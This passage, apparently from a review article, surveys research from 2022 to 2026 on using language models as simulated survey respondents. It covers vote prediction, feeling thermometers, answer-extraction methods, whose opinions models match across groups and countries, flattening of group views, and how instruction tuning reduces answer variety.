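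The match was also high within most subgroups. The clear exception was pure independents, who lean towards neither party. GPT-3 predicted their votes poorly, especially in 2020. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these people hard to predict, because they know and care less about politics and are more conflicted about the candidates. That is a fair defence, but the exception also suggests that much of the success came from the party and ideology in the backstory, since it is easy to guess how a strong Republican will vote.

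The team recommended using silicon samples to try out question wordings and find promising hypotheses before paying for human respondents. GPT-3's part in the word-list experiment cost $29. The team did not claim that a model could stand in for a particular person, which later researchers tried to achieve with digital twins.

### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

In 2023, Bisbee and colleagues tried the method on "feeling thermometers", which ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). These questions are harder because a model has to predict how strongly people feel as well as which side they are on. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, using their politics, education, income and other traits, and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answer 30 times for each. This produced 3.6 million ratings. The main analysis covers 11 social and political groups.

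Every ChatGPT average fell within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the human average, though that is a wide margin on this scale. The order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also largely the same. The match was worse when the researchers divided respondents by party. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors were often 10 to 20 points and would make American society look more hostile than it is.

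ChatGPT's ratings also varied too little. Bisbee and colleagues showed what this would do to a researcher who used them to plan a survey. In 2012, Americans who identified with a party rated their own party 47.4 points warmer than the other one on average. The number of people needed to detect a change in this gap is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and a 99% chance of detecting a real change. In the later ANES data, $\delta$ is 7.8 and $\sigma$ is 31.4, which gives about 300 people. In ChatGPT's data, $\delta$ is 12.5 and $\sigma$ is 16.1, and the researchers calculated that 33 people would be enough. With the real figures, a survey of 33 people would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the change.

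Political scientists usually want to know how opinions vary with people's traits, for example whether older people feel colder towards immigrants than younger people with the same income and party. They estimate this with a regression, which gives each trait a coefficient for how much the rating changes with that trait when the others stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and the synthetic ratings. Of the ChatGPT coefficients, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. In about 15% of cases, then, a researcher using the synthetic ratings would have found a significantly different relationship in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's coefficients were most accurate for ideology. It overstated the importance of party and did much worse on other traits.

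The persona's politics also mattered most when the researchers changed the prompt. Errors rose sharply for the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians when the prompt included only demographic traits, but stayed nearly the same as with the full persona when it included only party and ideology.

The results also changed over time. The researchers ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings differed from April's by no more than chance would explain. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were cooler. Nobody outside the company could say why. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping an open model on their own computers, but that takes expensive hardware and more technical skill.

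Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test because the survey is famous and American, and it predates ChatGPT's training cutoff. ChatGPT did worse on other surveys and in other countries.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Argyle and colleagues used a base model, while Bisbee and colleagues used an instruction-tuned one, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), including several members of Argyle's team, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*.

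Each prompt described a person with one trait who liked, disliked or was neutral about a group, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans. The model completed that person's opinion of the group, and GPT-4o classified the 5,400 replies. In a check on 450 of them, GPT-4o agreed with three human coders about as well as they agreed with each other.

When the tuned models were given the same unfinished sentence as the base models, about two thirds of their replies included remarks from the standpoint of an AI assistant, and 40% moralised about the opinion. For the base models, both figures were around 1%. Adding an instruction not to editorialise or respond as an assistant cut the assistant remarks to about a quarter of replies but led to more refusals.

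Even with this instruction, the tuned models expressed the persona's stated attitude only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. A third of the personas disliked the group in question, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, but only 9% of the tuned models' were. Prejudice is one of the things social scientists most want to measure, and a model trained to avoid expressing it will understate how common it is.

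The test included no human answers, so it shows whether a model will play a role but not whether it does so accurately. Lyman and colleagues do not recommend base models in general, because these can struggle with complex tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

### Eight ways to extract an answer

Argyle and colleagues read the vote from the probability of the next word. Others have had the model choose from a list, write freely or state percentages. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight such methods by producing 32 million simulated responses. They used the American vote in 2016, the German votes in 2017 and 2025, and seven questions about social and cultural change from a 2021 Pew survey. The ten open models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. (Two Qwen models count twice, with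 and without their reasoning mode.)

The table shows how much each method improved the prediction of individual votes over the first method, which resembles Argyle and colleagues' procedure. The score is the macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each candidate or party, F1 combines the share of predicted voters who actually voted that way with the share of actual voters whom the model identified. The macro average counts every option equally, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most popular party.

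| Method | What the researcher does | Gain, US 2016 | Gain, Germany 2025 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Reads the probabilities of the options at the start of the reply | – | – | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | Does the same, but allows only tokens that belong to an option | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
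| Restricted choice | Makes the model output one valid option in a fixed format | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Has the model write its reasoning before the option | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | Has the model state a probability for every option | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Lets the model reply freely, then has it match the reply to an option | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
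| Open-ended distribution | Lets the model reply freely, then has it turn the reply into probabilities | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The last column covers the largest models on all four surveys. It measures how well their answers agreed when the researchers changed only the presentation of the options, by using letters instead of full text or reversing the order. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With the first-token method, these changes often produced a different answer. The smallest models gave inconsistent answers with every method.

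Ahnert and colleagues also compared the distribution of answers within each subgroup with the human distribution. The most reliable method for matching it was to have the model state a probability for every option. On the two German elections, this reduced the total variation distance between the model and human distributions by 0.22 and 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities. It also avoids the unanimous groups that result when a model always gives the most likely answer.

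They recommend against token probabilities and suggest trying the restricted methods first. This recommendation does not overturn the 2022 results, because every model in the comparison was instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning makes next-word probabilities a worse guide to human opinion, and it includes many tasks that resemble choosing from a list in a fixed format. Also, for the 2016 American vote, no method matched the subgroup distributions significantly better than first-token probabilities did. The large gains came from the German elections, which have nine or ten options instead of three.

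Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from having models reason about a person before predicting their vote or survey answer. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their F1 scores fell by 0.01 to 0.02 on the three elections and rose by 0.04 on the Pew questions. The match with subgroup distributions improved slightly on three surveys and worsened slightly on the 2016 American vote. The Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode didn't help consistently either, and in some cases it made the match worse.

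Reasoning helps most with mathematics and logic, where a chain of correct steps leads to the answer. In the 2016 survey, a strong Democrat in California reported voting for Trump, and an extremely conservative Republican in Texas reported voting for Clinton. Reasoning from their listed traits would not have led to those answers. But the test covers only the default reasoning of two fairly small models, so a larger model or more structured reasoning might do better.

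On both German elections, the F1 scores of different set-ups varied by more than 0.35, even among those that beat a random reshuffling of the real answers. The set-ups differed in extraction method, layout of the options, model size and how the model sampled its words. An analyst could therefore make silicon sampling look useless or quite good on the same survey without changing the persona. Ahnert and colleagues add that many published studies describe their extraction method poorly or not at all, which makes it hard to know what a reported success or failure depends on.

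### A whole questionnaire in one prompt

Most researchers ask a simulated respondent each question in a new session, partly to follow Argyle and colleagues and partly to stop earlier answers from influencing later ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) tests whether this precaution is worthwhile. It compares "slow" sampling, with one question or a small block of related questions per prompt, to "fast" sampling, which puts the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The names don't refer to how long the model reasons, which the study did not vary.

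The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had 14 demographic traits, including religion, ethnicity, home language and class, but no party or ideology. The model answered 30 times per persona in each mode. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about whether acts such as bribery, divorce and abortion are justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

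| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time per simulated respondent | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total cost | $604 | $302 |
| Average error in the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the human standard deviation reproduced | 24% | 23% |
| Correlation with human associations, immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with human associations, ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Whether sampling was fast or slow made little difference to the averages or the spread. On 24 of the 27 questions, both modes missed the human average in the same direction. Lam and colleagues conclude that fast sampling is at least as good on every measure. This slightly overstates their results, because slow sampling was closer to the human average more often than fast sampling on the ethical questions where the model's answers varied at all. The main advantages of fast sampling are that it costs half as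 much and takes about a seventh of the time.

A model much newer than the 2023 ChatGPT still produced far too little variation. For seven of the ethical questions, including theft, bribery and violence against other people, every simulated respondent gave the lowest rating in both modes. Real Singaporeans also condemn these acts, but not unanimously. Their ratings of claiming government benefits dishonestly averaged 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20. The survey data may contain some codes for missing answers, since the lowest recorded value is −2 on scales that start at 0 or 1, but that could account for only a small part of the gap.

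The model came closest to matching the spread of human answers on homosexuality, where it reproduced about 70% of that spread in slow mode. But its answers were too permissive, averaging 5.05 in slow mode and 4.20 in fast mode, compared with 3.38 in the survey. It was also too permissive about divorce.

The simulations also reproduced the relationships between answers poorly. Views on casual sex and on fornication had an association (Cramér's V) of 0.40 among real Singaporeans but 0.88 in fast sampling. The researchers also used a statistical technique to map all the answers, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to give both. They scored the difference in shape between the simulated and real maps from 0 (identical) to 1 (no resemblance). The simulations scored between 0.47 and 0.76, while a random resample of the real survey scored below 0.001.

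These results look very different from the average gap of 0.026 that Argyle and colleagues found between human and simulated associations. But GPT-3 predicted one answer from 11 real answers, while GPT-5.4 generated all 27 from a demographic description, for a country that appears much less in English-language text than the United States. Lam and colleagues recommend using silicon samples of Singaporeans to suggest hypotheses and test question wording, which is close to what Argyle and colleagues proposed for Americans in 2022.

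## Whose opinions the models reproduce (2023–2026)

A model's opinions may fit one population badly, as GPT-5.4's did in Singapore, and another well. Researchers have therefore tried to identify whose opinions a model gives, both when it answers without a persona and when the prompt names a group. Later work followed the approach of two studies from 2023, one comparing models with groups of Americans and the other with the populations of different countries.

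### OpinionQA: models against 60 American groups

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from questions in 15 Pew polls and worked out how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people earning under $30,000, had answered them. They compared these answers with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models and five with further training.

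Their score for how closely a model matches a group on one question is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers and $N$ is the number of options. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers average it over all the questions. A model that is always one step away from a unanimous group on a four-option scale scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

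High scores are easy to get. Suppose a group's answers split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across four options. A model that spreads its answers evenly and a model that always picks the first option would both score 0.75, so the same score can come from too much variety or too little.

The table gives the scores of davinci, a base model from OpenAI, and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The models date from 2020 to 2022, so the scores don't describe current models.

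| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Among these groups, the base model's answers came closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, and the tuned model's to those of liberals and people with high incomes. The common claim that tuned models have liberal opinions comes from this result. But the tuned model matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than the base model did.

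Text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. To see whose opinions it matched, Santurkar and colleagues increased the share of each group's most common answer until it dominated. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 then matched liberals and moderates well, because it gave the typical liberal answer as if all liberals agreed.

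Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. All nine matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the people who gave feedback on OpenAI's models were over 65. This cannot fully explain the poor match, because the base models, which were trained without such feedback, also matched older people poorly.

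The researchers then prompted the models to answer as one of 22 groups, on 500 questions where opinion differs sharply. They specified the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biography, or through an instruction to pretend to belong to it. For each question they counted only the way that worked best, which favours the models. Most models' answers came somewhat closer to the group's, but by about the same amount for every group, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did.

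### GlobalOpinionQA: models against countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same for countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one assistant, which their employer, Anthropic, had trained on human feedback and a set of written principles. They scored its similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the model's and the country's answers, averaged over the questions.

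When the prompt didn't include a country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even in those countries, its answers could differ greatly from public opinion. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

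Durmus and colleagues next asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. For countries such as China and Russia, its answers became most similar to those of people in the country named, but they could still be far off on individual questions. About 31% of both Russians and Americans call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default. When answering as a Russian, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose the latter. Its explanation cited conservative Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity.

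The team also had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and had native speakers check the translations. Asking in Russian did not make the model's answers more like those of Russians, and they remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans.

### Three errors that one score can hide

The Russian example contains three errors. The model's default answers were far too permissive on average. Its answers in the Russian role varied too little. It also exaggerated the difference between groups, producing a large gap between its default answers and its answers in the Russian role on a question where Russians and Americans were equally likely to object.

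These errors can cancel out in the results for a whole population. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid G)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[X \mid G])$$

Here $X$ is a person's answer and $G$ is that person's group. The first part is the spread within groups, and the second is the spread between the groups' averages. Suppose two parties of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100.

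| | Average, party A | Average, party B | Standard deviation within each party | Average, everyone | Standard deviation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 26.9 |
| Model | 25 | 75 | 10 | 50 | 26.9 |

The model matches the average and spread for the population as a whole, but it puts the parties 50 points apart instead of 20 and shows less than half the real variation within each party. Checking only the overall result would not reveal these errors.

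### Flattening and misportrayal

*Flattening* means that simulated members of a group answer more alike than its real members do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), with 3,200 US participants and 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. They used open-ended questions because multiple choice can hide differences in what people say. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times for each identity.

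The models' replies varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were particularly uniform, and 100 replies from either model usually fell into only three of five categories. GPT-3.5 sorted the models' replies into these categories while people sorted their own, which could account for part of the gap between models and people on this measure, but the other measures did not depend on sorting. When asked what it is like to be non-binary in America, the models often described how difficult it is to have one's pronouns ignored. The human participants gave more varied answers, and one used both "he" and "they".

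The researchers also looked for what they call misportrayal. They asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to answer as they imagined a member of a different group would, then tested whether a model's answers were closer to those of the real members or those of the outsiders. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per question. The table counts the comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

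| Identity | "What is it like to be …?" (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |

On the political questions, the models also resembled outsiders more often than not when they answered as women (26 of 48) or members of Generation Z (27 of 48). Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine a blind person giving this answer, but blind people have views on immigration for the same kinds of reasons as everyone else. The models showed no such pattern when judging whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to either people's or models' answers.

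Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre generally brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though it helped less for white identities. They also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure that accounted for meaning.

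*Social Bias or Social Desirability* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It uses factorial survey experiments, which ask respondents to judge descriptions of fictional people whose traits the researchers vary systematically. Each model judged every description 200 times. The tuned models' ratings varied less than those of human respondents. The base models' ratings varied more, but many of their replies were not valid answers.

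### Party stereotypes and the order of the facts

For American politics, at least, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) provides the best evidence on exaggerated differences between groups, as opposed to flattening within them. The draft compares commercial and open models with more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. The models took the role of each respondent and answered 30 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration.

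For individuals, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which gave 72.1% of the answers correctly. The researchers also report how far each model reduced the errors of a simple rule, which is always to give the majority's answer:

$$\text{PRE} = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1}$$

$E_1$ is the number of errors the rule makes and $E_2$ is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.346. Based on these two figures, the rule would have been right about 57% of the time, so the personas helped.

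The next table shows how far GPT-3.5's estimates of support for a policy were from the survey's, as the median over the 30 questions.

| Group | Respondents | Median error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 9 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 11 |
| Independents | 5,168 | 11 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 9 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 16 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 |
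| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 |

The error for everyone combined is smaller than the error for any party because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse for uncommon combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, but their numbers only partly support this. GPT-3.5's median error was as large for white Republicans, who are not rare, so its main problem was with Republicans in general. There is stronger evidence of a problem with the combination in that GPT-3.5 seems to have correctly predicted the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the questions, compared with 83% for white Republicans. Even that is uncertain, since a survey of 121 people has a margin of error of up to nine points.

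Shor and colleagues also used all 30 answers to place each real and simulated respondent on a single political scale. Almost every model put the parties too far apart, with an estimated gap 94% too wide for GPT-5 mini and 256% too wide for Claude 3 Haiku. Bisbee and colleagues had found the same tendency in ChatGPT's feeling-thermometer ratings. The models appear to exaggerate the gap because they rely heavily on the party named in the persona and much less on the persona's other details.

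A newer model can be more accurate for the whole population but less accurate within parties on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of about 7 points for the whole population, against 9 for the much older GPT-3.5. Its error within parties, averaged across them, was about 22 points, against 16 for GPT-3.5.

Another experiment tested whether the order of the facts in a persona affects the model's answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 200 respondents 100 times, with the same wording, and shuffled the demographic and political details each time. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41% across runs. The smallest range, for increasing border patrols, was 6 points. Some of this variation could be randomness in the model's answers. If each answer were a coin toss, the percentage among 200 people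 would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs even with the order fixed, and the observed standard deviations were between 1.3 and 4.0 points. The experiment therefore shows that a single run with 200 personas is unreliable, but not how much of the variation comes from the order.

### What a country's name does

Evidence from Europe suggests that models understate the differences between groups. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, using personas with up to 20 traits. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and happiness.

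For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real averages of the 30 countries, then took the median over the questions. The results for Qwen were:

| Information used | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| The full persona of 20 traits | 0.44 |
| No model: the average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |

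Nearly all the improvement came from naming the country, and adding details about the person did not help. To check that the model was responding to the particular name, Wang gave every persona a wrong country. On questions with an ordinary scale, the correlation with the respondents' real country fell to 0.34, below the 0.40 for the same personas with no country name.

Within a country, the correlation between a person's real and simulated answers was only about 0.03. A regression using five demographic traits reached 0.21, so those traits carry some information that the model did not use. When Wang repeated one run, 95% of the variation among a country's simulated people was random. The simulated answers had about 0.6 of the human standard deviation within countries, and the spread between country averages was only 22% to 28% of the real spread, depending on the persona.

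For all 30 countries, Qwen's answers were also too high on the scale on average. With each question rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.18 for the model and 0.06 for a prediction that averaged neighbouring countries' answers. The neighbour average cannot be used in a region without surveys.

For 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked countries backwards. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. In 10 of the 11, higher numbers on the survey's scale meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave the range of numbers without saying what they meant. When Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words, the model no longer did worse on these questions. Without this test, a researcher might have concluded that the model had no information about European attitudes to homosexuality, when it had only misread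 the scale.

These are small models, and larger ones are generally better at such tasks, so the correlations probably understate what the best models of 2026 can do. The pattern is harder to dismiss because it matches what Durmus and colleagues found for Russia. A model can roughly predict what people in a country think without predicting how they differ from one another.

### Moral attitudes across countries

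*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) focused on moral opinion. It used World Values Survey answers from 55 countries on whether 19 acts are justifiable, and Pew's 2013 survey of 39 countries on eight moral issues.

For open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in the verdict, such as "People in [country] believe divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never justifiable". They averaged the difference in log probability over five such pairs of verdicts and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. They could not get probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they asked those models for a rating on the same scale. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the real averages, over all combinations of country and topic.

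| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the upper rows as a sign that larger and instruction-tuned models better reflect moral attitudes in different cultures. The figures are weak evidence for this because they mix knowledge of how people judge different issues in general with knowledge of how countries differ. People almost everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, and a model that had learned only this would have a positive correlation. The effect can be large. In Wang's European results, the correlation was 0.82 over all countries and questions together, but the median for a single question was 0.44.

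The lower rows are also hard to interpret. A model with 70 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned less about moral opinion than one with 9 billion, so the negative values may come mainly from comparing sentence probabilities, which also depend on how common each phrase is. The researchers also coded missing survey answers as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, which lowers the averages and makes countries with many missing answers look stricter than they are.

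Averaged over all the models, the largest errors were for political violence (0.95 on the scale from −1 to 1), suicide (0.92) and stealing (0.84), and the smallest was for the death penalty (0.36). Where a public condemns an act almost unanimously, a model whose rescaled scores are near the middle will be almost a full point off, however well it ranks the countries. The smaller error for the death penalty therefore does not necessarily mean that the models captured opinion on it better.

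### Why the errors occur

Researchers have proposed three main causes: who wrote the training text, the language of the prompt, and instruction tuning. SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, allows a partial test of these because it covers people from more than 130 countries and compares the general population with particular groups.

Americans and other English speakers wrote much of the text the models learned from. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson add that text is rarely labeled with its author's identity, and that when a text does mention someone's identity, someone outside that group may well have written it. This is a plausible explanation of misportrayal. The names experiment fits it, since people's names often appear beside text they wrote.

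The SimBench scores fit the broader claim less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on the American questions from OpinionQA, but 48 on surveys from Africa, 45 on the European Social Survey and 20 on surveys from Latin America (predicting that answers split evenly among the options scores 0). If the amount of text from a region determined the score, Europe should be well ahead of Africa. The comparison is rough because the surveys ask different questions. Scores also depend heavily on the type of question. The same model scored 71 on a set of classic moral dilemmas and −38 on the Moral Machine, a game about whom a self-driving car should spare.

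Hu and colleagues also measured how much a model's score fell when it had to predict a particular group instead of the whole population, on the questions where groups differ most. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for politics, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The losses may be largest for religion and politics because these traits are more closely tied to opinions, so a model that relies on stereotypes can make larger errors. A shortage of text about religious people seems an unlikely cause, since they are not rare in the world or in books.

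**The language of the prompt.** There is little evidence on how the prompt's language affects the match between models and people. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions, the model's answers did not move closer to those of people who speak the languages, but they tested only one model, in 2023, trained mostly on English text. SimBench uses English versions of every question, and Wang's European personas were also in English.

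**Instruction tuning.** To find out at what point instruction tuning stops helping and starts to hurt, Hu and colleagues measured disagreement among people with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people choosing option $i$ out of $K$ options. It is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly divided. For 13 pairs of models, the researchers compared the base model with its tuned version. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and turned into a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

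A further analysis found that tuning directly added 6.5 points to the score, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but took away 1.7 points by making their answers less varied. Larger models gained on balance. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning.

Hu and colleagues and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson disagree about where the lack of variety comes from. Wang and colleagues blame the loss function of pre-training, the quantity that training reduces, because it rewards a model for the most likely text. Hu and colleagues argue that pre-training preserves variety and later training removes it. In pre-training, the model in effect reduces

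$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of answers in the text and $q$ the model's. Training on human feedback instead reduces $D(q \,\|\, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the distribution that the feedback favours. Take a question with two answers that people give equally often, and a model that never gives one of them. In pre-training its loss is infinite, because one $q_i$ is 0. In feedback training, even if $\sigma$ is also evenly divided, the loss is only log 2, or about 0.69. The second kind of training makes it cheap to drop an answer that half of people give.

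Hu and colleagues have the stronger argument. The first formula is smallest when the model matches the human distribution exactly, so pre-training doesn't push a model to leave out minority views that appear in its text. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested had all had further training, so their results can't show that pre-training caused the lack of variety. One of the four had learned from examples without moralising replies, and its answers also lacked variety, which suggests that removing the moralising is not enough to restore it.

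Jang and colleagues found that the gap between sampled answers and real opinion widened with each stage of tuning. More pre-training on ordinary text left the gap unchanged, which again suggests that the instruction data is the cause. For researchers who need an answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt slightly between personas, which reduced the error by 21%.

Tuning also changes which answer a model rates most likely, not only the spread of its predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of 26 million responses by 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They scored each model by the probability it gave to each participant's actual response. Tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison, although the average difference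 was small (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models). Tuned models also picked the most common answer less often, which would not have happened if tuning had only made them too certain of that answer.

This seems to contradict SimBench, where most large tuned models beat their base versions. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. Binz and colleagues scored the probabilities that models assigned to participants' responses, while Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to state the percentages, which suits such models better.

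Binz and colleagues also found that newer base models predict people better, but that tuning worsens the predictions more with each generation. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between the base and tuned versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details to the prompt barely changed how well the models predicted that person's responses.

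Further training does not always make a model less like people. Researchers trained Centaur, a version of Llama, on responses from an earlier and smaller collection of experiments. On experiments it had not seen, it predicted participants' responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations. It also scored above its base model on SimBench, at 8.5, and kept the variety of answers that instruction tuning removes on questions where people disagree. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored higher, at 16.6, mostly because it did better on questions where people agree.

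## General-purpose models tested on moral verdicts (2023–2026)

By 2023 a general-purpose model shown 16 examples could predict moral verdicts better than Delphi, which had learned from 1.7 million. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 briefly described acts with the average ratings people had given them in five published studies. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car, and the scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.95. In one of the five datasets, it was above 0.93 for each gender and age group. Since the model gave only one set of ratings, those groups must have largely agreed with each other.

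GPT-3.5 rated the acts as a participant would, but the 16 examples in the prompt came with ratings that showed it how people use the scale. The test therefore falls somewhere between asking for the model's own verdicts and asking it to predict people's. The researchers also checked for training-data leakage, where a model does well on a test because its training text included the results. They concluded that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios.

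Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote". They thought moral ratings might be especially easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious from a description, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where considerations conflicted. It did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, as people did, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suggested using models to try out ideas and test questions before a study, and to check its results afterwards.

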